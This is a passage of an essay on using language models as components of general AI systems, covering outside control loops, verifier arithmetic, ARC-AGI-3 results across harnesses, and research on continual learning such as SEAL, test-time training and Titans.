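The timing also differs. He offered controlled fine-tuning as one way to query a transformer, which a system does when it needs an answer. DeepSeek used its graders to train the model before release. After release, the weights stay fixed, and the other parts of a system prompt the model, as they would have prompted GPT-3.

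The prompt has become a better interface, though. Guo and colleagues found that few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt and produced the scores that started the argument, consistently lowers DeepSeek-R1's performance. They advise users to describe the problem and the form of answer they want. Training has moved much of the work of querying from the prompt into the weights, so it is done once for all users. A module that fine-tuned the model for each new task would be closer to what nostalgebraist wrote, but it would have to change the weights during use and learn from far fewer than 5.3 million attempts.

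## Controlling a fixed model from outside

Most users of a leading model cannot change its weights, but they can control what goes into the model and what happens to its output. A program can ask the same question several times and keep an answer that passes a test. It can run code that the model writes and paste the result into the next prompt, which is known as tool use. It can also store notes and retrieve them later, or start fresh copies of the model on parts of a problem. In 2020, Leo Gao sketched an early design of this kind, a search program that queries a language model.

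The gain comes from combining steps, since none of this makes the network better at a single step. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gain can be.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A part that is right 90 percent of the time completes 50 steps in a row with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent.

Suppose a perfect checker inspects each step, and the model gets three tries. A step now fails only when all three tries fail, with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or 95 percent, with the same model.

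A system needs far fewer steps when a checker can test each one. If the checker can judge only the finished job, the system has to repeat whole runs until one succeeds, which takes 194 runs on average, or about 9,700 steps. With a check after every step, the same job takes about 56 steps, including retries.

Perfect checkers are rare outside mathematics and some kinds of programming. Let p be the model's accuracy on a step and f the share of wrong answers that the checker lets through, and assume that it accepts every right one. With unlimited tries, the answer that the system finally accepts is right with probability

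q = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the model gets a step right 90 percent of the time (p = 0.9) and the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers (f = 0.1), an accepted answer is right 98.9 percent of the time (q = 0.989), and a 50-step task succeeds 58 percent of the time. Allowing more tries cannot help, because the system stops at the first answer the checker accepts. Getting back to 95 percent would take a checker that accepts fewer than 1 percent of wrong answers.

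| Model's accuracy per step | Checker | Tries per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 90% | Perfect | 3 | 95% |
| 90% | Passes 1 wrong answer in 10 | Unlimited | 58% |
| 50% | Passes 1 wrong answer in 10 | Unlimited | 0.9% |
| 99% | None | 1 | 61% |

A flawed checker therefore helps a good model much more than a poor one. A model that is right 99 percent of the time with no checker does about as well as the 90 percent model with the flawed checker. On these numbers, a builder could reasonably spend money on either a better model or a checker.

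All of this assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model makes the same mistake every time, even a perfect checker can only report that the job has stalled.

### Three ways to build the loop

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argues that language models cannot plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system built on this distinction. A puzzle with toy blocks shows how one round works. Block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

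1. The controller gives the language model the problem, including the rule that a hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.
2. The model proposes a plan that begins "pick up A, put it on B".
3. Checkers, which Kambhampati calls critics, examine the plan. One simulates each action and finds that the first is impossible, because C is on A. Others may check timing, resources or style.
4. The controller collects the complaints and adds them to the next prompt.
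5. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when every critic that tests correctness accepts, or when the allowed number of rounds runs out.

GPT-4 solved about a third of such block puzzles by itself. With a program checking its plans and up to 15 rounds, it solved 82 percent. If each round had been an independent one-in-three chance, 15 rounds would have solved 99.8 percent, so GPT-4 must have gotten some puzzles wrong nearly every time. When the actions and objects in the same puzzles were given misleading names, GPT-4 and the checker together solved only about 10 percent. The new names didn't affect the checker, which works on the formal rules, but GPT-4 now rarely suggested good plans.

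Kaya Stechly, Kambhampati and a colleague found in 2023 that the content of the criticism hardly mattered when GPT-4 tried to colour graphs. Most of the gain came from having several attempts and a program that recognized a correct one. GPT-4 also did worse when it had to criticize its own answers, because it rejected good ones. Later models check their work better, but the result shows why Kambhampati insisted on outside critics.

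AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on problems for which a program can score any proposed solution. It keeps failed and partly successful attempts and builds on them.

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results.
2. The controller picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others that did well or took a different approach, and pastes them into a prompt with their scores.
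3. A language model writes changes to the code.
4. The controller applies the changes, runs the new program and measures its score.
5. It stores the program and the score, and starts again.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success does not displace other approaches. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 trick twice, needs 7 × 7 = 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. In DeepMind's tests, it did worse without the stored programs and worse with only a small language model, so neither the search nor the model accounts for the results alone.

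Recursive language models address the limit on how much text a model can usefully take in at once. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of MIT published the design in 2025. Suppose a user has a file with thousands of customer messages and wants to find every pair of customers who complained about the same thing.

1. The system stores the file as a variable in a programming environment. The main model sees the question and the length of the file, but not the contents.
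2. The model writes code that prints the first few lines, to learn how the file is laid out.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the file into pieces and sends each piece to another call of a language model, with an instruction to label the complaints.
4. The labels come back as data, and the model writes ordinary code to match them.
5. It inspects the result, fixes problems with more code or more calls, and returns an answer.

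On a test that asks for pairs in this way, GPT-5 scored below 0.1 percent when it read the text directly and 58 percent as a recursive language model. The measure penalizes both missing and false pairs. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of entries, and a loop in a program makes every comparison. But the design has no built-in checker, so if a call mislabels a complaint, the code uses the wrong label when it matches pairs.

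### ARC-AGI-3: what the test asks

The clearest measurements of what outside control adds come from a set of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

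The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human tester completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In its own tests, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions.

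The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score much lower, at about 48 percent on the 25 public games. Official scores come from 55 other, harder games that ARC Prize withholds from the public.

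At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. A model that finished every level at the cut-off would have earned about 4 percent, so Opus 4.6 finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted for difficulty.

These models had no tools and no advice about strategy. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software around the model, to tell them they were playing a game and should try to win. The harness carried their visible replies forward from turn to turn. The foundation chose this plain setup because designers can build their own intelligence into a harness. To show this, it published one that replays human solutions to the public games and so needs no intelligence from the model. Another, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on a different game.

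### From 0.5 to 100 percent

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short, according to its page *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which lists no cost.

OpenAI then investigated Sol's poor result and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. OpenAI switched on two general settings it already used in its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3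 to 38.3 percent, while producing a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but the comparison is invalid because Sol was playing the easier public games. The article's account of the dispute over fairness is more useful. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings open to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but not harnesses made for the test. The older OpenAI interface used in the official runs may also have lacked features that Anthropic's already offered, so even the official gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July may be partly due to a difference in memory.

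When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its "provider adapter" harness keeps Astra's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results on the 55 held-back games, shown below with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
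|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9 percent score, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had also mistakenly compared them. At maximum effort in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent with Sol to 62.7 percent with Astra, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping Astra's weights fixed added another 36 points, also at maximum effort.

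Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. Reusing earlier work apparently helped more than thinking hard again every turn. Losing earlier work may also explain why, in the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with low effort, though this is a guess. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. At low effort, it may do a little thinking in private and then lose it.

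By November several models were near the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The table gives no effort, cost or harness. In Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report, some of the scores appear separately for each harness:

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
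| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% |

ARC Prize's table lists 97.46 percent for Argon and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. Both match the adapter column, so the table's figure for Fable 5.2 very likely comes from an adapter too. If so, which company leads also depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but slightly behind it with an adapter.

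### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The strongest evidence for control from outside comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was run on the same public games in three setups with its weights unchanged. It scored 13.3 percent in the standard harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports a score of 95.4 percent in a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan before taking real actions.

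The 95.4 percent score somewhat overstates Schema's performance. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves and could see the public games while building the harness. They also gave games that scored below 80 a second run at higher effort and counted the better score. Nor does using a harness guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which covers mostly self-reported results, entries for the public games range from 5.2 percent at a cost of $2,912 to 100 percent at $2,986. A $400 entry scored 99.0 percent, while an $18,000 entry scored 38.1 percent.

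The adapter is a different sort of evidence because it contains nothing about games. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and the adapter restores that condition. Astra scores 36 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness, but I would not read that difference as the size of a missing module. Whether the adapter helps or the standard harness hurts, a model used as an AGI component performs much worse unless the rest of the system keeps a good record of the model's earlier work.

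The scores also don't show which part of a model's training produced its ability, because OpenAI credits Astra to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. They don't show how broad the gains are either. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game proves little, since the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

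Astra learned the games quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. That run cost about $315 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and end at a definite goal.

### A mathematician, a model and a proof checker

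In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. Faisal writes that ARC Prize's organizers see the same abilities at work in that work as in ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This checking mattered because small error rates compound over long tasks. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the whole proof would be sound with probability e⁻¹⁷, or about one in 24 million. No one could have read a proof that long, or trusted it without the computer's checks. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*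 (2026).

Lean provided certainty by rejecting invalid steps, but it cannot suggest valid ones, and checkers like it had existed for years without anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis. It also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. People have to confirm that, but the statement is only a few lines long, so a specialist can read what needs human checking in minutes rather than going through 17 million lines.

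In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By that account, Claude did more than fill in details, and it contributed most at the end. Nobody has repeated the work without Alpöge, so it is unknown how far Claude would have got with a weaker guide or none. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks confirmed both versions.

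In this case, a language model worked as a component at a level well above most people, with an expert guiding it and a perfect checker, Lean, verifying its output. Few other fields have such a checker.

### A controller that knows no language

Most systems have no expert like Alpöge to steer them, so they still face the problem, raised in the 2021 draft signed "nost", of how a controller that knows no language could write good prompts.

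AlphaEvolve's controller contains no knowledge of language. It copies programs and scores into a template, and the only rule it needs is that a higher score is better. The knowledge of language comes from the people who wrote the template and from the model that processes it. Kambhampati's controller works similarly, since it passes on critiques that the critics produce in a fixed format.

A controller can even improve its own prompts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), by Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a program that keeps a list of instructions, sorted by how well a model did on sample problems with each one. The program shows the list to a language model and asks for a better instruction, tests the reply on the samples, and adds it to the list. Apart from running these steps, the program only sorts numbers. For school-level word problems, this search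 found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With that instruction, Google's PaLM 2 solved 80.2 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for "Let's think step by step", which people had written.

A controller that knows no language can still find good prompts, as long as something can score the results. Without a score, it cannot tell a good prompt from a bad one.

Most current systems avoid the puzzle by making the controller a language model. In a recursive language model, the main model writes the prompts for the other calls. In ARC-AGI-3, models decide what to note down and which tools to build. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game. It then added separate programs for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and another to compare its predictions with the screen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026)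 describes an agent built on an open model that keeps confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when its input fills up. The agent scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

Gary Marcus took these systems as support for the modular view, in which intelligence comes from joining a network to parts of another kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings. He was right that symbols would be useful, but the network produced them itself, without an attached symbolic module. Astra invented a shorthand in its notes for objects, positions and planned moves, and ARC Prize found the same behaviour, less precise, in other models.

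Hand-built control also seems to lose value as models improve. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs, which won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model's performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. The third-place entry included one component to propose actions and another to choose between them, but it did best with both switched off. Sol needed a harness like Schema to score above 90 percent on the public games, but two months later Astra scored above 90 percent on the harder games with two general settings. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as chain of thought did when it moved from a prompting trick into the training of OpenAI's o1.

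That trend supports the scaling view in its wider sense, which includes reinforcement learning, much more than it supports scaling alone. The foundation reported in March 2026 that the latest models with only pretraining, and no reasoning before they answer, did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, the easy puzzles from 2019. The models that now manage their own tools and notes have all had a great deal of training after pretraining.

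nostalgebraist's conclusion comes out of this fairly well. He asked for a more effective way of querying transformers, and nothing in his argument required the part that does the querying to be something other than a transformer. His 2021 puzzle did assume a controller that knows no language, and builders found that they could usually drop that assumption. The parts that have stayed outside the network are simple ones: a loop, a place to run code, a store of notes and, where the task allows it, a checker. Yet in November GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 30 points lower without the provider adapter, which both keeps private reasoning and compacts long records, so better models continue to benefit from outside help with memory.

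## Whether a component must keep learning after release

Notes, checkers and other parts outside the language model don't change the model itself. After GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of a game, its weights are the same as before it started. People get better at a job by doing it, so a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks has to improve with practice too. It is less clear whether the language model has to be the part that learns.

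Suppose an insurance company hires a woman to handle claims for water damage. In her first week, she looks up every rule and asks a colleague about every odd case. Six months later, she has learned from handling claims which repair firms pad their invoices and how to tell from a few photographs that a leak is older than the customer admits. She has also noticed a kind of damage that fits none of the company's categories.

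Continual learning is lasting improvement of this kind, from experience gained after release. Several other techniques resemble it.

| Technique | What happens to the language model | An employee who worked this way |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | It gets all the earlier work as input for each new task, and its weights stay fixed | Rereads six months of files before every claim |
| Stored notes | The harness saves short notes, and the model reads some of them later | Forgets everything overnight but keeps a notebook |
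| Periodic retraining | The developer replaces it with a version trained on newer data | Leaves after six months, and a successor who has studied the files takes over |
| Continual learning | It changes lastingly as it works | Gets better at the job |

Researchers disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever agreed it was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that methods for changing a model's weights may be closer than people assume.

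### One good explanation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) that a transformer could form a new concept from one good explanation and keep it. His example was quantum capacitance, a term from the physics of very small electronic devices. Someone new to the term finds it confusing at first, but after a couple of descriptions and some thought, she has a mental picture of it that she can use and build on from then on.

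Byrnes argued that someone learning a new idea from a physics textbook needs so little material because she already knows a lot. The textbook's analogies point her to ideas she understands, and she combines a few of them. Her knowledge of the rest of physics rules out most of the wrong combinations. She can also try several versions of the new idea on the same few examples.

Byrnes was confident that a future GPT could learn the term from a large amount of text containing it, because training would adjust the model's weights a little each time. He doubted that one good explanation in the training text would be enough, and doubted even more that the model could invent the concept. He granted that a model can respond quickly and flexibly to an explanation in its prompt. But the prompt changes only the model's activations, the temporary values the network computes as it processes a text. He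 thought activations could take the model no more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts that people often used in its training data.

Byrnes had very low confidence in the post and almost deleted it. In 2023 he added a notice telling readers not to assume he still agreed with "all or even most" of it.

His doubt about single explanations has some experimental support. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one short passage at a time, then asked it questions without showing the passage again. It answered 33.5 percent correctly, compared with 32.7 percent before the training.

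### Imitating someone who learns

Six years later, Byrnes (2026) made a narrower argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. It concerns models that learn by imitation, as a language model does in pretraining when it predicts what people wrote. Byrnes starts from what he calls "real" continual learning. His examples are the human brain and programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Such learners can start with almost no knowledge, reach expert level, and discover things nobody has shown them. He writes that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert.

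He then imagines the following experiment:

1. A program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its own weights over a million steps.
2. A transformer trains on a record of the whole run, learning to predict each move.
3. Researchers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by predicting one move after another.
4. To keep improving as the original program would, the transformer has to work out what millions of further weight changes would have done, while its own weights stay fixed.

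Byrnes thinks no real transformer could do this. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would eventually find the original learning program and run it, but training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of weight changes would produce is to make them, and a system that makes them is no longer just imitating.

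A model trained on everything written by claims handlers could therefore imitate both the employee in her first week and a colleague with six months' experience. By Byrnes's argument, it could not imitate how she learns over those six months, at least not in a way that would work in a field nobody has written about.

This argument applies directly to scaling alone, because pretraining is imitation, but much less to systems that keep fine-tuning a model on new experience. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or cannot scale to superintelligence. He expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning, in the form of a program that changes weights.

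In the comments, Byrnes proposes a test of whether a long input could replace learning after release. Developers would remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training text, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its input and ask it hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts of linear algebra make sense only in terms of one another. A student's understanding changes as she studies, so a sentence that baffled her in the first week is clear by the sixth. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and any notes it writes are as unfamiliar to it as the textbooks.

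One commenter replied that the activations a model stores for earlier text can do much the same job as changed weights. The model could write a good explanation of a matrix, then draw on the stored activations for that explanation in later steps. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, but thought it plausible that further scaling would fix it. Byrnes answered that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot take in so many dependent ideas at once.

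Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt acts on a transformer layer like a change to its weights, which gives the commenter's reply some support. They didn't show that the change is large or useful enough to replace months of study. When Byrnes described the linear algebra test in March 2026, nobody had run it. He also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. That impression may be out of date, because Lean's community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, though a proof can be new without needing new concepts.

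### Learning from failure

Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, thinks a model has no good way to update its knowledge after it fails, so "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly" (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*). He said "I don't think I would call it AGI" unless models can work through difficulties and get themselves unstuck. He left OpenAI to work on the problem.

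The reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 has a related weakness, since the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. But the employee may learn more from a failure than from many successes. When she finds out that a claim she approved was fraudulent, she rereads the file to find what she missed and reads later claims with that in mind.

Language models can already learn to some extent within a session. Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models now have less trouble getting unstuck, at least in small games with fixed rules. Whether they retain what they learned after the session still depends on what the harness saves.

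### Notes, costs and retraining

A model that can save notes may not need to keep learning after release. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models are getting better at using notes and at finding information in long inputs, and predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Some models are still worse at this than others. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple that Claude ignored.

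The choice of notes matters because the system has to leave out most of what the employee reads, hears and writes. If that amounts to 30,000 words a day, 125 working days come to 3.75 million words, or about 5 million tokens. That is five times the million-token input that Amodei described as already allowing a good deal of learning.

A note can easily record which repair firms pad their invoices, but it is harder to write down how to recognize an old leak. Byrnes points out that if a person could send her finished notes back to her past self, they would not help much, because her past self would still have to learn what they mean. If the employee had her later notebook on her first day, she would avoid a few mistakes, but she would not be as good at the job as she would be by the time she wrote it.

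However, a language model starts with far more general knowledge than a new employee, so it can make better use of such a notebook. If it lacks only facts about the company, notes may well be enough. They are least likely to work for the new kind of damage she noticed, because they would have to explain a concept the model doesn't have.

Perhaps practical drawbacks and product design, more than any missing ability, keep models from learning on the job. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback as lost certification, not computing time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply only to one exact set of weights. If the insurer's model changed every night, the company would start each morning with an untested model. The employee changes too, but if she learns something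 wrong, the mistake doesn't spread to thousands of copies.

*In-Cell Learning* proposes letting a model keep learning without changing the released file. The release paperwork might then remain valid, but the tests were meant to show how the model behaves. Learning changes that behavior, so the old results may no longer apply.

The potential gains are very large despite these costs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel imagines AI systems that can copy and merge everything they learn. An insurer with such a system could give every office what the employee learned in six months at once. Patel also dismisses the idea that businesses are merely slow to adopt new technology as "cope" for missing capabilities. Because the gains are so large, cost is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

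Frequent retraining would avoid changing the model while it is working. The developer could train a new version each month on the insurer's latest files and test it before release. The model would repeat a mistake for up to a month before learning from it, which many employers could accept. But retraining from scratch is very expensive, and further training of an existing model can degrade what it learned earlier.

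It may also learn very little from the files. When Zweiger and colleagues trained their model on 200 passages together, its score on questions about the passages fell from 32.7 to 32.2 percent. A monthly update would probably need many restatements of each lesson, and the employee's files mostly record what she decided, with little about how she reached those decisions.

Even if an AGI must learn continually, its language model might not have to. Another part could do the learning and pass on what the language model needs, as long as the language model can understand it. That should work for facts such as the names of repair firms. But if a new concept takes months to grasp, the part that uses it probably needs to change too.

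### A model that writes its own training text

Zweiger and colleagues found a way to get much more out of a single passage. Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own fine-tuning data, much as a student rewrites a textbook chapter as notes. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
2. A program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list.
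3. The program takes the passage away and asks the model questions about it.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the score for that list.

To teach the model to write useful lists, the researchers took 50 passages and had it write five lists for each. They kept the best list for each passage, fine-tuned the model to write more like those, and then did another round with the improved model.

The second step fine-tunes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, an adapter of the size they used consists of two smaller matrices, one 4,000 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,000. The product of these two matrices is added to the original, so training sets 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

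The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's lists, before it learned to write them well | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's lists, after it learned to write them well | 47.0 | 43.8 |

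With 974 questions, the difference between 46.3 and 47.0 percent could easily be due to chance, but the gain over the passage alone is far too large for chance to explain. This result partly answers Byrnes's doubt from 2020, since a model can turn one explanation into many and learn from those. But the researchers chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its input. The experiment is therefore closer to remembering a fact, such as which firms pad their invoices, than to understanding a difficult concept, such as quantum capacitance.

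SEAL also forgets earlier material as it learns. When the researchers gave the model a series of passages and fine-tuned it after each one, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because new training changes weights that older knowledge depends on. The model's performance did not collapse completely, and the researchers had added nothing to prevent forgetting. Still, a component that lost some of its earlier lessons with every new case would not improve much over months of use.

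Testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds, and a full round of 750 tests took about six hours on two high-end processors. The tests also need questions with known answers, and nobody writes those at the end of the employee's day. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage.

SEAL comes close to nostalgebraist's "fine-tuning controlled by another module", except that the model controls its own fine-tuning. The researchers also describe a version that fits his words better, in which a separate teacher model writes the training data and is rewarded when the student improves. Their test with GPT-4.1's lists was a simple form of this, using a teacher with no special training.

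### Fine-tuning for a single question

Test-time training is an even more direct use of fine-tuning to query a model. The system adjusts the model's weights for a question before answering it, and usually discards the adjustment afterwards. If a puzzle comes with a few solved examples, the system can rotate and flip them to make more, train an adapter on the enlarged set, and then prompt the model for the answer.

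Zweiger and colleagues also tried this on puzzles from ARC, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, using a model with 1 billion parameters. The model chose which variations of the puzzle examples to train on, how fast to train and for how long. After reinforcement learning improved these choices, 72.5 percent of its attempts led to a correct answer, up from 20 percent. The model solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its prompt.

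The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so 72.5 percent means 29 successes. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best training settings, which people had worked out. Even so, the same starting model solved none of them when prompted and all eight when trained with those settings. This is an example of what nostalgebraist suspected, that a prompt can be a very poor way to find out what a transformer can do.

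With test-time training alone, the system discards the adapter and loses what it learned from each case. Some newer methods try to make the changes last, or to make them faster. One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana released in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and produce an adapter immediately, without a separate fine-tuning run. This is a fairly literal case of another module controlling the change, though Byrnes replied that it was not "real" continual learning in his sense.

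*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights using feedback on the answers it gives during deployment. The system also retrains the model on earlier experiences, a common way to limit forgetting. Of these methods, this is the closest to how the employee learns, because she too learns from the outcomes of her own decisions.

### Memory that changes during reading

Another approach builds the learning into the network. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention, which handles recent text, with a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. The memory changes most when something surprises it. For each token, it tries to predict one set of numbers from another, and its error ℓ determines the update:

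S_t = η S_{t−1} − θ ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α) M_{t−1} + S_t

M is the memory's weights, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. θ controls how much a new surprise changes the memory, η controls how much of the previous surprise carries over, and α controls how much of the old memory fades. The model adjusts all three as it processes its input.

Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 2, and the right value is 10. With squared error, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 10), or −16. If the step size θ is 0.1 and nothing fades or carries over, the memory moves up by 1.6. If the memory had been at 9, it would have moved up by only 0.2.

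At 760 million parameters, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6 percent for a standard transformer. Titans also worked with inputs of more than 2 million tokens. But *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper on this kind of memory, notes that typically no learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared. It therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

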